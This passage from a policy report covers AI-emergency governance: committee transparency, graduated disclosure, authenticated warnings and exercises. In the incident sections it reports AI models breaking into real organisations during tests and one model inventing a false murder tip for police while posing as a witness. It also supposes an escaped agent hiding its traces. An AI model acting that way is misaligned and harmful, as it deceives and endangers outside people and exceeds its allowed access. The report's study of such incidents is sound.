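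## Open or closed deliberation: names, minutes, votes and reasons

*Transparency of reasons* means publishing the evidence and arguments for a decision, but not who said what. For example, an official who halts an AI model can publish the reasons without revealing which committee experts argued against the halt. *Transparency of process* means publishing who took part, what they said and how they voted. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who drew a similar distinction, argued that the public often gains more from full reasons than from watching the discussion. An emergency body can decide separately whether to publish names, interests, evidence, dissent, votes and transcripts, so it doesn't have to choose between an open meeting and a secret one.

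### How an audience changes a committee

People tend to prepare better when they expect outsiders to check their work, which economists call the *discipline effect*. Publicity also deters capture, because if a member slants advice to favor a company, people who know about the connection can see it.

An audience can also make the advice worse. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how members who doubt their own ability agree with the group to avoid being the only one who is wrong. Confident members may exaggerate their differences to look clever. Either way, the official who relies on them learns less about what they believe.

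Members who speak for governments may also posture. David Stasavage, whose *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) compares public and private bargaining between states, has argued that representatives who bargain in public push the positions their own side likes best. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents a model in which less skilled negotiators hide their lack of skill by bargaining more aggressively when their own side is watching. On a public call about a runaway Chinese model, a Chinese official could hardly admit that the American evidence was convincing.

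Publicity may also move the debate elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, predict that a committee required to publish transcripts will settle its disagreements beforehand, over lunch or in a colleague's office, and then present a united front. *Negotiating with your mouth full* makes a similar argument about governments, using data on informal breaks in three decades of negotiations in the EU's Council.

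Secrecy distorts decisions too. Swank and colleagues model a committee of three that should act only if all three members see evidence for acting. Outsiders see the decision but not the discussion, and never learn whether the decision was right. If the committee acts, they infer that all three members agreed, which suggests competence. If it does nothing, they suspect that the members disagreed. If outsiders initially give each member a 50% chance of being competent, then by the model's formulas this rises to 64% when the committee acts and falls to 46% when it doesn't. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes act when only two of them have seen evidence for it. A secret emergency committee could likewise declare an emergency partly to look united.

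### What changed at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Its members believed that staff taped their meetings to write the minutes and then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts since the 1970s. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the rule to new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can now compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

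The transcripts show a lot of disagreement that does not appear in the published votes. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, classified members' remarks at meetings from 1989 to 1997. In the corrected figures, voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time but voted against it only 7.5% of the time. Members without a vote that year disagreed more often, 19.3% of the time.

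Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the same 72 meetings to test whether members with careers to protect hold back when they expect publication. They found that members did become less willing to voice dissent after 1993. Swank and colleagues give the counts for voting members, leaving out 1993 itself:

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on the proposed rate | 325 | 320 |
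| Disagreements voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Disagreements voiced by regional bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

Voiced disagreement fell by 71% among the governors, who work together in Washington, and by 29% among the presidents, who are spread around the country. One would expect this difference if the governors had started to argue in private first. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that the real exchange of ideas took place at a board meeting the day before, without the presidents. But Meyer arrived after the change, so he could not compare the two periods.

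Dissenting votes fell by 63%, which makes the result harder to interpret. The Fed had published votes all along, so the new rule did not expose them any further. Members who kept quiet in the discussion may have felt obliged to vote with the chairman, or they may have agreed with him more often. Swank and colleagues doubt that decisions had become easier, since the Fed changed its interest rate ten times in the later period but only five times in the earlier one.

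Hansen and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing members within the same meeting. Changes in the economy affect everyone in the room, but newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The study follows the 19 members who were in office when the news broke, using meetings from 1989 to 1997, and sorts their remarks into 40 topics with software. It treats the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the economic outlook discussion but have to improvise much more in the policy discussion, which begins with the chairman's proposal.

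The table gives the change among newcomers after 1993, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. The percentages are shares of the earlier average for all members.

| | Outlook discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | 48% more | 78% more |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Statements made | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

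Newcomers came better prepared but took less part in the debate. They also became slightly less likely to use the language of dissent, although Hansen and colleagues found no significant effect when they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure. The evidence that newcomers conformed is therefore stronger for participation than for open disagreement.

Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring how much a member's topics turned up in other members' later remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that the effect on preparation was at least as strong as the effect on conformity. However, a member can raise an influential topic and still be wrong about it, and the researchers say their result does not show that policy improved.

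In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) use 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate whether the advice got better. Publication reduced disagreement on average, but it raised the estimated chance that a member recommended the right policy. Advice was better in recessions and worse in booms. The main reason was that members who leaned towards high or low interest rates moderated their views to look like impartial experts. This is the most encouraging result for openness, but the "right" policy is itself an estimate from the statistical model.

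The same study found a form of posturing after 1993, when regional presidents' recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own districts, which they had not clearly done before. An AI committee with members nominated by governments should expect something similar if it publishes what each member says.

### From interest rates to emergencies

These findings apply only partly to AI emergencies, and the benefits of publicity apply less well than the costs. Publicity improved preparation at a committee that meets about every six weeks, but experts who join a call within the hour have almost nothing to prepare. They will improvise most of what they say, as members did in the part of the Fed's meetings where newcomers went quiet. Hansen and colleagues also left out the FOMC's 35 conference calls in those eight years, the closest it came to emergency meetings.

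Keeping quiet about a doubt also does more harm in an emergency. A Fed member who says nothing at one meeting can raise the doubt at the next, usually before much harm is done. If an engineer on an AI emergency call suspects that a second copy of the model is running somewhere and says nothing, the next morning may be too late to raise it.

The risk of capture, by contrast, is a reason for openness, although none of these studies measured whether publicity stopped members from favouring a company. Such favouritism is probably a greater risk for AI than for interest rates, because one decision can help or ruin a particular developer.

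The Bank of England's rate-setters argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues think this compromise keeps most of the discipline that publication brings, with little of the conformity. An emergency call could copy it, with forty minutes of private argument followed by ten minutes in which each expert writes a paragraph of advice for later publication.

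### The secret committee of 2009

Keeping committee members' names secret has a worse record than keeping their discussions secret. The WHO's influenza committee first met in April 2009, and for more than fifteen months the public knew the name of only its chair, John Mackenzie. The committee's advice was worth a lot of money, because the WHO's move to its highest pandemic alert in June 2009 triggered vaccine contracts that governments had already signed.

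The WHO said it withheld the names so that outsiders could not pressure the members. But it published on its website the names and declared interests of the members of a separate group that advised it on vaccines.

In June 2010 Cohen and Carter's *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, an investigation in the medical journal BMJ, revealed that the expert who wrote WHO guidance on antiviral drugs had been paid for other work by Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drugs. Director-General Margaret Chan had refused the journalists' request for the declarations of interest from the meeting that led to the guidance, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*. A report by the British politician Paul Flynn for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also criticised the secrecy. Flynn called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was" (Scientific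 American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*).

The payments concerned guidance from 2004, not the committee that advised Chan in 2009. But nobody outside the WHO could show that the committee was free of such ties, so suspicion about the guidance spread to the declaration. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the same journal, pointed out that most of the experts had disclosed their industry ties elsewhere. The WHO was therefore partly hiding information that its advisers were willing to share.

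Chan replied that the members had welcomed the secrecy as protection, and that the WHO had always meant to name them when they finished. In the same reply, she said that an independent review committee had received the records of every meeting (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, 2010). Critics also distrusted the reviewers. The BMJ investigation objected that 13 of the 29 reviewers were already part of the WHO's system for the health regulations, which had managed the response (Intellectual Property Watch, *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation*, 2010).

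The WHO published the names of its H1N1 committee members in August 2010, after it had declared the pandemic over. *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) reported that five of the 16 members had past or present ties to drug companies. The review committee later found no sign of commercial influence, but concluded that secrecy had increased the suspicion it was meant to prevent. The WHO normally named its advisers at the end of a one-day meeting, which did not suit a committee that worked for over a year. The reviewers recommended that the WHO disclose experts' identities and relevant ties when it proposes to appoint them.

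The WHO now publishes the committee's membership, advice and main reasons after each meeting. In July 2022, when the committee split over mpox, Tedros announced that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. The WHO published the arguments of both groups without saying who had made them.

Published reasons have also exposed a weak decision. In April 2019 the committee on Ebola in DR Congo advised against declaring an emergency, partly because it saw no added benefit in doing so. The regulations do not include that test, and legal scholars could object because the reason was published. Critics still lack minutes, members' individual views and much of the evidence the committee saw, so they can't tell whether members backed a unanimous statement because they agreed or because they were tired.

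### Shares, employers and clearances

Experts' financial ties to AI companies would be larger than the drug-company ties, and would bias some experts against a halt and others towards one. An expert with $2 million of shares in a developer would lose $200,000 if a halt cut their value by 10%, while a colleague with shares in a rival might profit from the same halt. Job offers, research grants and free computing time can create a similar bias, but a list of shareholdings doesn't include them.

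Excluding everyone with a tie would be simple but would require a larger roster. In the earlier calculation for a committee that needs ten members, a roster of 45 experts gave a 96% chance of reaching enough of them within an hour. If five in every sixteen had to stand aside, the same share as had ties in 2009, about 31 would remain and the chance would fall to about 60%. The roster would have to grow to about 65 to bring the chance back to 96%.

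A workable rule could let people answer questions but not give advice if they work for the affected developer or a direct rival, or own a significant stake in either. Experts with smaller or older ties could take part if the body disclosed those ties. Every expert should also have to stop trading in AI companies as soon as the body contacts them, since the contact itself is valuable information.

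A security clearance creates a different conflict, because the government that grants it can usually take it away. An expert whose career depends on a clearance may hesitate to contradict that government, and may be unable to explain their advice in public. The body should therefore disclose which government has cleared each member, just as it discloses each member's employer. If a government insists on keeping a specialist's identity secret, that person could brief the committee but should not sit on it, and the committee should state in its published reasons that an unnamed official gave evidence.

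### What to publish, and when

| Item | Publication | Main argument for that time |
|---|---|---|
| Names and interests of everyone on the roster | At appointment, updated yearly | Critics can object before an emergency |
| Who joined the call and who stood aside | With the decision | Nobody can lobby them during the call |
| Reasons, and a summary of the evidence | With the decision | Others can check the reasoning at once |
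| Arguments against, without names | With the reasons | Doubts reach the public, and doubters stay protected |
| Count of experts' votes and range of their estimates | With the decision | A bare result hides disagreement |
| Votes by governments | Same day | Governments should answer for their choices |
| Full evidence papers | After 60 days, unless still dangerous | Outside experts can test the conclusions |
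| Each expert's vote and written advice | After one year | Experts answer for their advice once the pressure has eased |
| Recording of the discussion | To the independent reviewer at once; not to the public | Members can think aloud |

Publishing the whole roster addresses the WHO's worry about pressure on members, because a company can learn that 65 people might advise on its case but not which of them will be on the call. It could still try to build relationships with all 65 over several years, so the list of interests needs regular updates.

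The experts' estimates may be more useful than their votes. In the invented figures used earlier, halting a model was worthwhile if the danger had more than a 2% chance of being real. If ten experts each put that chance at 5%, all ten would vote that the danger wasn't real, even though the official should order the halt. Each expert should therefore write down a probability before the discussion starts, which also limits conformity because nobody has heard the chair's opinion yet.

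Releasing the evidence papers after 60 days has a precedent in trade. Park and Kim (2023), in *International Bureaucrats under the Spotlight*, describe how the WTO began in 2002 to release documents 60 days after circulating them, having previously withheld them for at least six months. An AI body would have to withhold anything that could help an attacker, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards.

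The one-year delay in publishing experts' individual votes is a compromise. Immediate publication would expose experts to angry users, a company's lawyers and perhaps their own governments during the emergency. But if the votes were never published, a careless or biased member could serve repeatedly without outsiders noticing. Governments don't need the same protection, because their representatives act on instructions and other states have to know who blocked a measure. Their bargaining before the vote can stay private, which reduces posturing.

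Keeping the recording from the public is the most debatable choice in the table. Historians would lose a valuable source, and the Fed has continued to function while publishing its transcripts after five years. But the Fed's policy discussions contained fewer questions after it adopted this practice, even with the delay, and a committee with an hour to understand an unfamiliar system needs questions above all. The reviewer's access provides a check in the meantime, as it did when Chan handed over the WHO's records. The body must tell members about the recording before they speak, since a court or a parliament may one day force its release.

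## What to tell the public and other states about the danger

An emergency body can explain how it reached a decision while revealing very little about the danger itself. If thieves have copied a model that can break into power grids, the body can safely publish its experts' names, but describing how the thieves got in might help other thieves. *Graduated disclosure* means giving different audiences different amounts of information at different times. Health officials and software engineers have done this for years, with mixed results.

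### What secrecy can protect

Some facts are useful mainly to attackers. Anyone who reads a working method for getting round a model's safeguards can try it within minutes, and a detailed description of a software flaw is almost as dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because the organisations had asked not to be named. A runaway agent with internet access could also find a public notice listing the traces that gave it away, and stop leaving them.

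Intelligence sources need protection too. If a government learned of a secret training run from an informant inside the building, a detailed warning could get the informant killed. Intelligence agencies therefore write a second version of a report that leaves out clues to its source, so they can share it more widely. The line between the two versions is called a *tear line*. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials similarly publicised Russia's plans but not how they had learned of them. Some allied governments doubted the warnings, as is usual when the evidence is left out.

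Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information. A developer loses money if rivals learn how it trains its models, but a warning rarely needs to include that. A hospital, for example, needs to know which service is under attack and how to block the attacker, and this reveals little about the model's design.

The fear of alarming markets deserves more respect. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency funds. Customers queued the next day to withdraw their savings, and the queues ended only after the government guaranteed deposits. A year later the Bank of England secretly lent two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS, up to £61.6 billion. It revealed the loans in November 2009, after both had repaid them. Northern Rock's savers were behaving sensibly, since those who withdraw first get their money and each withdrawal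 weakens the bank. Secrecy is easiest to defend when one person's precaution harms others in this way. Most precautions against an AI-driven attack help other people too. For example, a hospital that secures its network also makes its neighbours a little safer.

### What silence costs

People can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard of, and neither can other AI developers and testers. PBS reported that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests. The cause was an internet connection that should not have been there. If Anthropic had found and published the April case in May, other testers would have had a reason to watch their own connections before the British test went wrong in July.

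Disclosure also catches errors. Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The first announcement was therefore incomplete, but waiting for a complete one would have delayed disclosure of the other three cases by another six weeks. An emergency body should expect its first notice to contain mistakes and say so in the notice.

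Keeping a software flaw secret also protects users less as time passes, because attackers can find the flaw themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 0.5% chance of finding it each day. The chance that they have found it within 90 days is then 36%. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 5%, the cumulative chance is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. An embargo that made sense when people searched by hand may now give users almost no protection, while those who could have disconnected the product still don't know about the flaw.

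### Do people panic?

Sociologists have looked for mass panic in fires, floods and bombings since the 1950s and have rarely found it, though officials often say they keep quiet to avoid it. Lee Clarke reviewed this work in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people in disasters seldom lose control and usually help those around them, including strangers. On 11 September 2001, nearly everyone below the floors where the planes struck got out of the World Trade Center, mostly by walking down the stairs in good order. Survivors of the July 2005 London bombings gave the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues many more accounts of people helping than of people pushing past.

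These disasters are imperfect comparisons for AI, because the danger was visible and most people could tell what to do. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 is a closer comparison, since nobody could see the radiation and officials contradicted one another for two days. Pennsylvania's governor then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That advice covered about 3,400 people, but around 144,000 left. People greatly overreacted to the advice, but they left in an orderly way, mostly driving to relatives and friends.

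So the research supports telling people, but a vague warning about a dangerous AI model might lead thousands of businesses to disconnect harmless systems that somebody depends on. Whoever issues the warning can avoid this by naming the affected service, saying who can carry on as normal and giving the time of the next update.

Clarke and his colleague Caron Chess later used the term *elite panic* for officials who fear the public's reaction so much that they withhold information or impose needlessly harsh measures. The travel bans imposed after South Africa reported Omicron fit this description better than anything the travellers did. An emergency body should probably worry more about panic among governments than among the public.

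### Fukushima's rating

The international scale for nuclear accidents runs from 0 to 7, and each step is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011, and Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 the next day. By 15 March, the head of the French regulator had publicly put it at level 6. The Japanese regulator raised its rating to level 5 on 18 March. On 12 April, a month after the accident began, it raised the rating to level 7, which only Chernobyl had reached before.

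The Japanese regulators had a reasonable excuse for some of the delay. The station had lost power, many instruments had failed, and it took time to estimate how much radiation had escaped. But Seiji Shiroya, a member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, told the *New York Times* that announcing level 7 immediately could have caused panic.

The late rating probably put few people in physical danger, because the evacuation did not depend on it. By the evening of 12 March, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. The government may have done more harm by withholding forecasts from SPEEDI, a computer system that predicted where the wind would carry radiation. Officials did not pass the forecasts to the town of Namie, and many of its residents fled northwest into a district where the fallout later came down. The science ministry gave the forecasts to the American military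 on 14 March but published none until 23 March. Namie's mayor, Tamotsu Baba, likened the withholding to murder. Investigators later disagreed about whether the forecasts were good enough to guide an evacuation, since they were made without data on how much radiation was escaping. The ministry could have published them with a warning about this limitation.

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff during the crisis not to use the word "meltdown". Within days of the accident, volunteers had started a project called Safecast to publish their own radiation readings. In an annual survey of well-educated, high-earning adults by the public relations firm Edelman, the share in Japan who trusted the government fell from about half before the disaster to a quarter after it. Nobody can say how much of that fall came from the changes to the accident's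 official severity rating, because people had also watched reactor buildings explode. But a rating that rises from 4 to 5 to 7 gives the public good reason to assume that the next official figure will also be too low.

The regulator could have helped by announcing on 15 March that the accident was between levels 5 and 7 and that it would publish a new estimate the next day. An AI body will also be tempted to publish the lowest figure it can prove, such as one confirmed copy of an escaped model when its experts think there may be hundreds.

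### Telling governments first: the WHO's two channels

The WHO reports outbreaks to governments on a restricted website, the Event Information Site, and to the public on another, Disease Outbreak News. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) studied all 242 public reports from 2020 to 2023, which covered 42 diseases in 89 countries. With rare exceptions, outbreaks appear on the restricted site before the public one. The WHO usually consults the affected state while preparing the public report, and it sometimes keeps a notification confidential at the state's request.

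The public criteria resemble the questions that states must ask before notifying the WHO. Staff may publish if an outbreak has an unknown cause and could affect travel or trade, if a known disease has shown that it can spread internationally, or if public concern is high enough to disrupt the health response. The WHO published its full decision tool only in February 2024. The grounds for publication in that tool include that information about the outbreak is already public and that an authoritative, independent account is needed. The WHO's staff say the reports help counter false information.

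In practice, the record has strange gaps. The WHO's first public report on COVID-19 appeared on 5 January 2020, six days after an outbreak-monitoring service had reported it. The WHO reported the Alpha and Beta variants this way but never Omicron, which spread faster and disrupted travel far more. Weets and colleagues suggest that this omission could have been chance, or a sign of the difficulties that travel bans had created. It would be understandable if staff held back to spare countries more bans, but outsiders can't check whether they did because the WHO does not publish its reasons for leaving an outbreak out.

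An AI body could copy the two channels, but it should not wait for news to become public, because outsiders may never notice an escaped model.

### Telling the people who can fix it

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often follows a system called *coordinated disclosure* and reports it privately to whoever maintains the program. The maintainer writes a fix, and the researcher publishes the details once users can install it. A deadline stops the maintainer from stalling. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days for a fix and, if one arrives in time, another 30 for users to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer gets seven days. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each private report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. These announcements let users know that a fix is coming without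 revealing much to attackers.

The system depends on maintainers having time to write fixes, but AI now finds flaws much faster than they repair them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that, by the security firm VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws had 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That means about 4% were marked as fixed. Publishing thousands of unfixed flaws when their deadlines expire would show attackers what to exploit, while extending every deadline would leave users exposed without knowing it. The best response is to send maintainers engineers and money, and to tell users how to reduce the risk while they wait.

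Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a fix exists. A developer may have no reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its operators, and a trick that bypasses one model's safeguards may work on a rival's. Every developer whose model might be affected then needs the details, even though each additional recipient could leak them. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in the first week. The chance that nobody leaks it that week is about 90% with ten developers, but only 14% with 193 governments. This is a good reason to warn all governments but give the working method to only a few technical teams.

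### How AI incidents have come out

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police site, the model filled in the form and posed as someone who might know about the killing. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

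The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, so a shorter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Those nine days still mattered in principle, because if the false tip had passed the spam filter, it could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and a short email on 28 September would have been enough to prevent that.

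Anthropic's report, published on 9 October, did not name the police, who identified themselves the same day. This seems the right way to divide control, because a company may owe victims anonymity, but they should remain free to speak. An international body's confidentiality rules should preserve that freedom unless a victim's statement would help an attack that is still under way.

Disclosure after the British test of July 2026 came in stages. AISI alerted other testers to the danger in a first report on 4 August, a week after it had shut down its agents. Fuller analyses by AISI and Anthropic, published together on 23 October, examined why the model had behaved as it did. That was a good pace for a case in which no harm was still spreading, but in an emergency the first stage would have to come within hours.

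### Secret rules and confidential files

The US administration has been much less open about its framework for testing advanced models before release. It finished the framework by 1 August 2026 but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

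On 30 October officials refused to release the rest, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In a letter summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they argued that disclosing the 30 records, 60 pages in all, could cause "grave damage to national security". Most of the records are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use a model before its release. The government has a decent case for hiding those names, since they could help foreign spies choose which companies to hack.

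The case for withholding all of the seven-page framework itself is weaker. A few passages might help someone cheat the tests, but those on which models the rules cover and who decides probably wouldn't. The secrecy also affects other countries. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a testing institute abroad could lose access to American models without having seen the rule.

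American agencies that withhold records in such lawsuits normally have to list each one and give the legal ground for keeping it secret. Outsiders know from the list in this case that the framework exists as a document, how long it is and what date it carries. An international body could publish a similar list of the records it withholds in every emergency, without waiting for a lawsuit.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires regulators and others who help apply the law to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets, source code, and information about investigations and national security. It also tells authorities to request only the data they strictly need. The article still allows emergency warnings, because it expressly preserves the duties of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. Confidential details may go to regulators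 outside the EU only if the two sides already have an arrangement that protects them. For example, European officials could send Brazil a bare warning about stolen model weights on a server in São Paulo, but they would need such an arrangement to send confidential files that might help find the weights. Negotiating one takes months, so governments should do it before an emergency.

### Who should hear what, and when

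The table lists proposed deadlines for giving each audience each kind of information. Each deadline runs from when the body's duty officer judges a report credible, which may be long before anyone can prove it.

| Audience | What is happening and what to do | Technical signs to look for | Which model and developer | Working attack method or unfixed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected states | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours, to named technical staff |
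| All other states | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 30 days after a fix |
| Developers | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours, if their models may share the flaw |
| Infrastructure operators | 2 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours | Same day as the fix |
| Public | 6 hours, or 1 hour if people must act | 48 hours | 72 hours | 30 days after a fix |

Nobody has tested these limits, and a rehearsal would probably change several of them. Operators hear before the public because a power company, for example, needs a few hours to fix a vulnerability that an announcement would reveal. Their head start is short because thousands of operators can't keep a secret for long, and some of their staff own shares and could trade on the news. The public learns the developer's name after everything else because early attributions are often wrong. Governments get the name sooner, marked as provisional, since they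 may need to contact the developer.

When each time limit expires, staff would release the information unless an official signs a note stating what harm disclosure would do and when that reason will no longer apply. A note could delay release by three days, and any further extension would need the agreement of the independent reviewer proposed earlier for shutdown orders. The body would publish the number of notes in force and the ground for each, as in the American list, so that outsiders could see whether officials had started signing them out of habit.

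The last column needs a different rule because a recipe for a pathogen is as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day, and some flaws are never fixed. Where no fix exists, the reviewer should decide every 90 days whether the details must stay secret. While they do, the body should publish only the fact that it is withholding something. This weakens the principle that secrecy lapses by itself, but the alternative is to publish weapon designs automatically.

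Intelligence agencies would object to such disclosure, because a service that shares a secret normally keeps the right to decide who else sees it. That custom would let the government that supplied the evidence veto a warning. To prevent this, the international body could accept secret evidence only if the government also provides a version that the body may publish. Some governments would then share less, but knowing about a danger helps the body little if it may not warn anyone.

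### Proving that a warning is real

A warning about a dangerous AI system may arrive while AI-made fakes are circulating. In July 2025 the US State Department told its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers. A forged order to disconnect a country's cloud services could do as much damage as an attack. People could also dismiss a real warning as a fake, perhaps because the company named in it had encouraged them to do so.

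*Digital signatures* solve most of the problem of authenticating messages to governments. The body creates two linked numbers, called keys, keeps one secret, and gives the other to each government in person, long before any emergency. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a signature, which the recipient checks with the other key. If anyone changes a single word, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone holding the secret key approved exactly that message, but it can't prove that the message is true or that nobody has stolen the key.

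Splitting the power to sign among several people makes it harder to steal. Suppose five officials in different cities each hold a separate key. Using invented figures, say each key has a 2% chance of having been stolen and each official has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, with thefts and absences unrelated.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can forge a message | Chance of sending a real one within ten minutes |
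|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 94% |

Two signatures seem right for a warning, because a ten-minute delay can matter, and three for an order to halt a service. Recipients should also confirm an order by phoning a number they already have, never one given in the message. A familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking, so both sides need to agree on a code in advance. If the attacker may also have compromised the phone network, embassies can deliver the message by hand.

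Ordinary people won't check signatures, so they need a few fixed places to look, such as the body's website, national broadcasters and government phone alerts, all carrying the same numbered text. Each notice should give the time of the next one, so that an unscheduled "update" looks suspicious. The body should also announce beforehand that its warnings will never ask anyone to pay, install a program or enter a password.

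An official warning system can send a false alert. On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state an alert about an incoming ballistic missile, because an employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no cancellation message ready. The governor knew within minutes that the alert was false, but he was slow to say so on Twitter because he could not remember his password. An AI body should write its retraction in advance and let a single duty officer send it after one confirming call.

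## Rehearsing the procedure: an hour-by-hour case and the signs of failure

Even a carefully written emergency procedure can fail if the phone number it lists reaches an empty office at night. Health and nuclear bodies look for such faults through exercises in which officials respond to an invented emergency as if it were real. Governments have started holding similar exercises for AI, though mostly each on its own.

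### What health and nuclear bodies practise

The IAEA holds its largest exercise, ConvEx-3, every three to five years. IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes the latest, on 24 and 25 June 2025. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă power station. An exercise that long runs overnight, so tired staff have to hand over to a second shift. The NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, practised tracking what governments outside the accident country decided and recommended. An AI body should give somebody that job, since it was other countries that imposed travel bans after South Africa reported Omicron.

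The WHO's Exercise Polaris tests the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for finding emergency staff and sending them where countries need them. In April 2025, more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and other partners spent two days responding to an invented virus (*WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response*, Saudi Medical Journal, 2025). More than 350 experts took part (Simmons, *Exercise Polaris*, 2025). The second round, on 22 and 23 April 2026, used an invented bacterium and involved 26 countries and territories and 600 experts (*Practicing today for tomorrow’s emergencies*, EMPHNET). Teams worked from the first detection through to requests for extra staff (*The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity*, PAHO). The WHO used a live survey to match those requests with staff partners could send, and promised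 a report on the lessons.

The Ebola emergency of May 2026 came about three weeks after the second round, and detection was the slowest step. Polaris was unlikely to expose that weakness, because the organisers of an exercise make sure the players find the outbreak. An AI exercise that opens with a phone call from the developer is also unlikely to expose slow detection.

### What AI exercises have found

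The most informative results on AI come from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which the research institute RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

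The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They couldn't test the model independently, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. Negotiations with other countries were too slow. The players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. The officials also had a conflict of interest, even if they had never taken money from the developer, because acting against it meant admitting that their government had backed a dangerous product.

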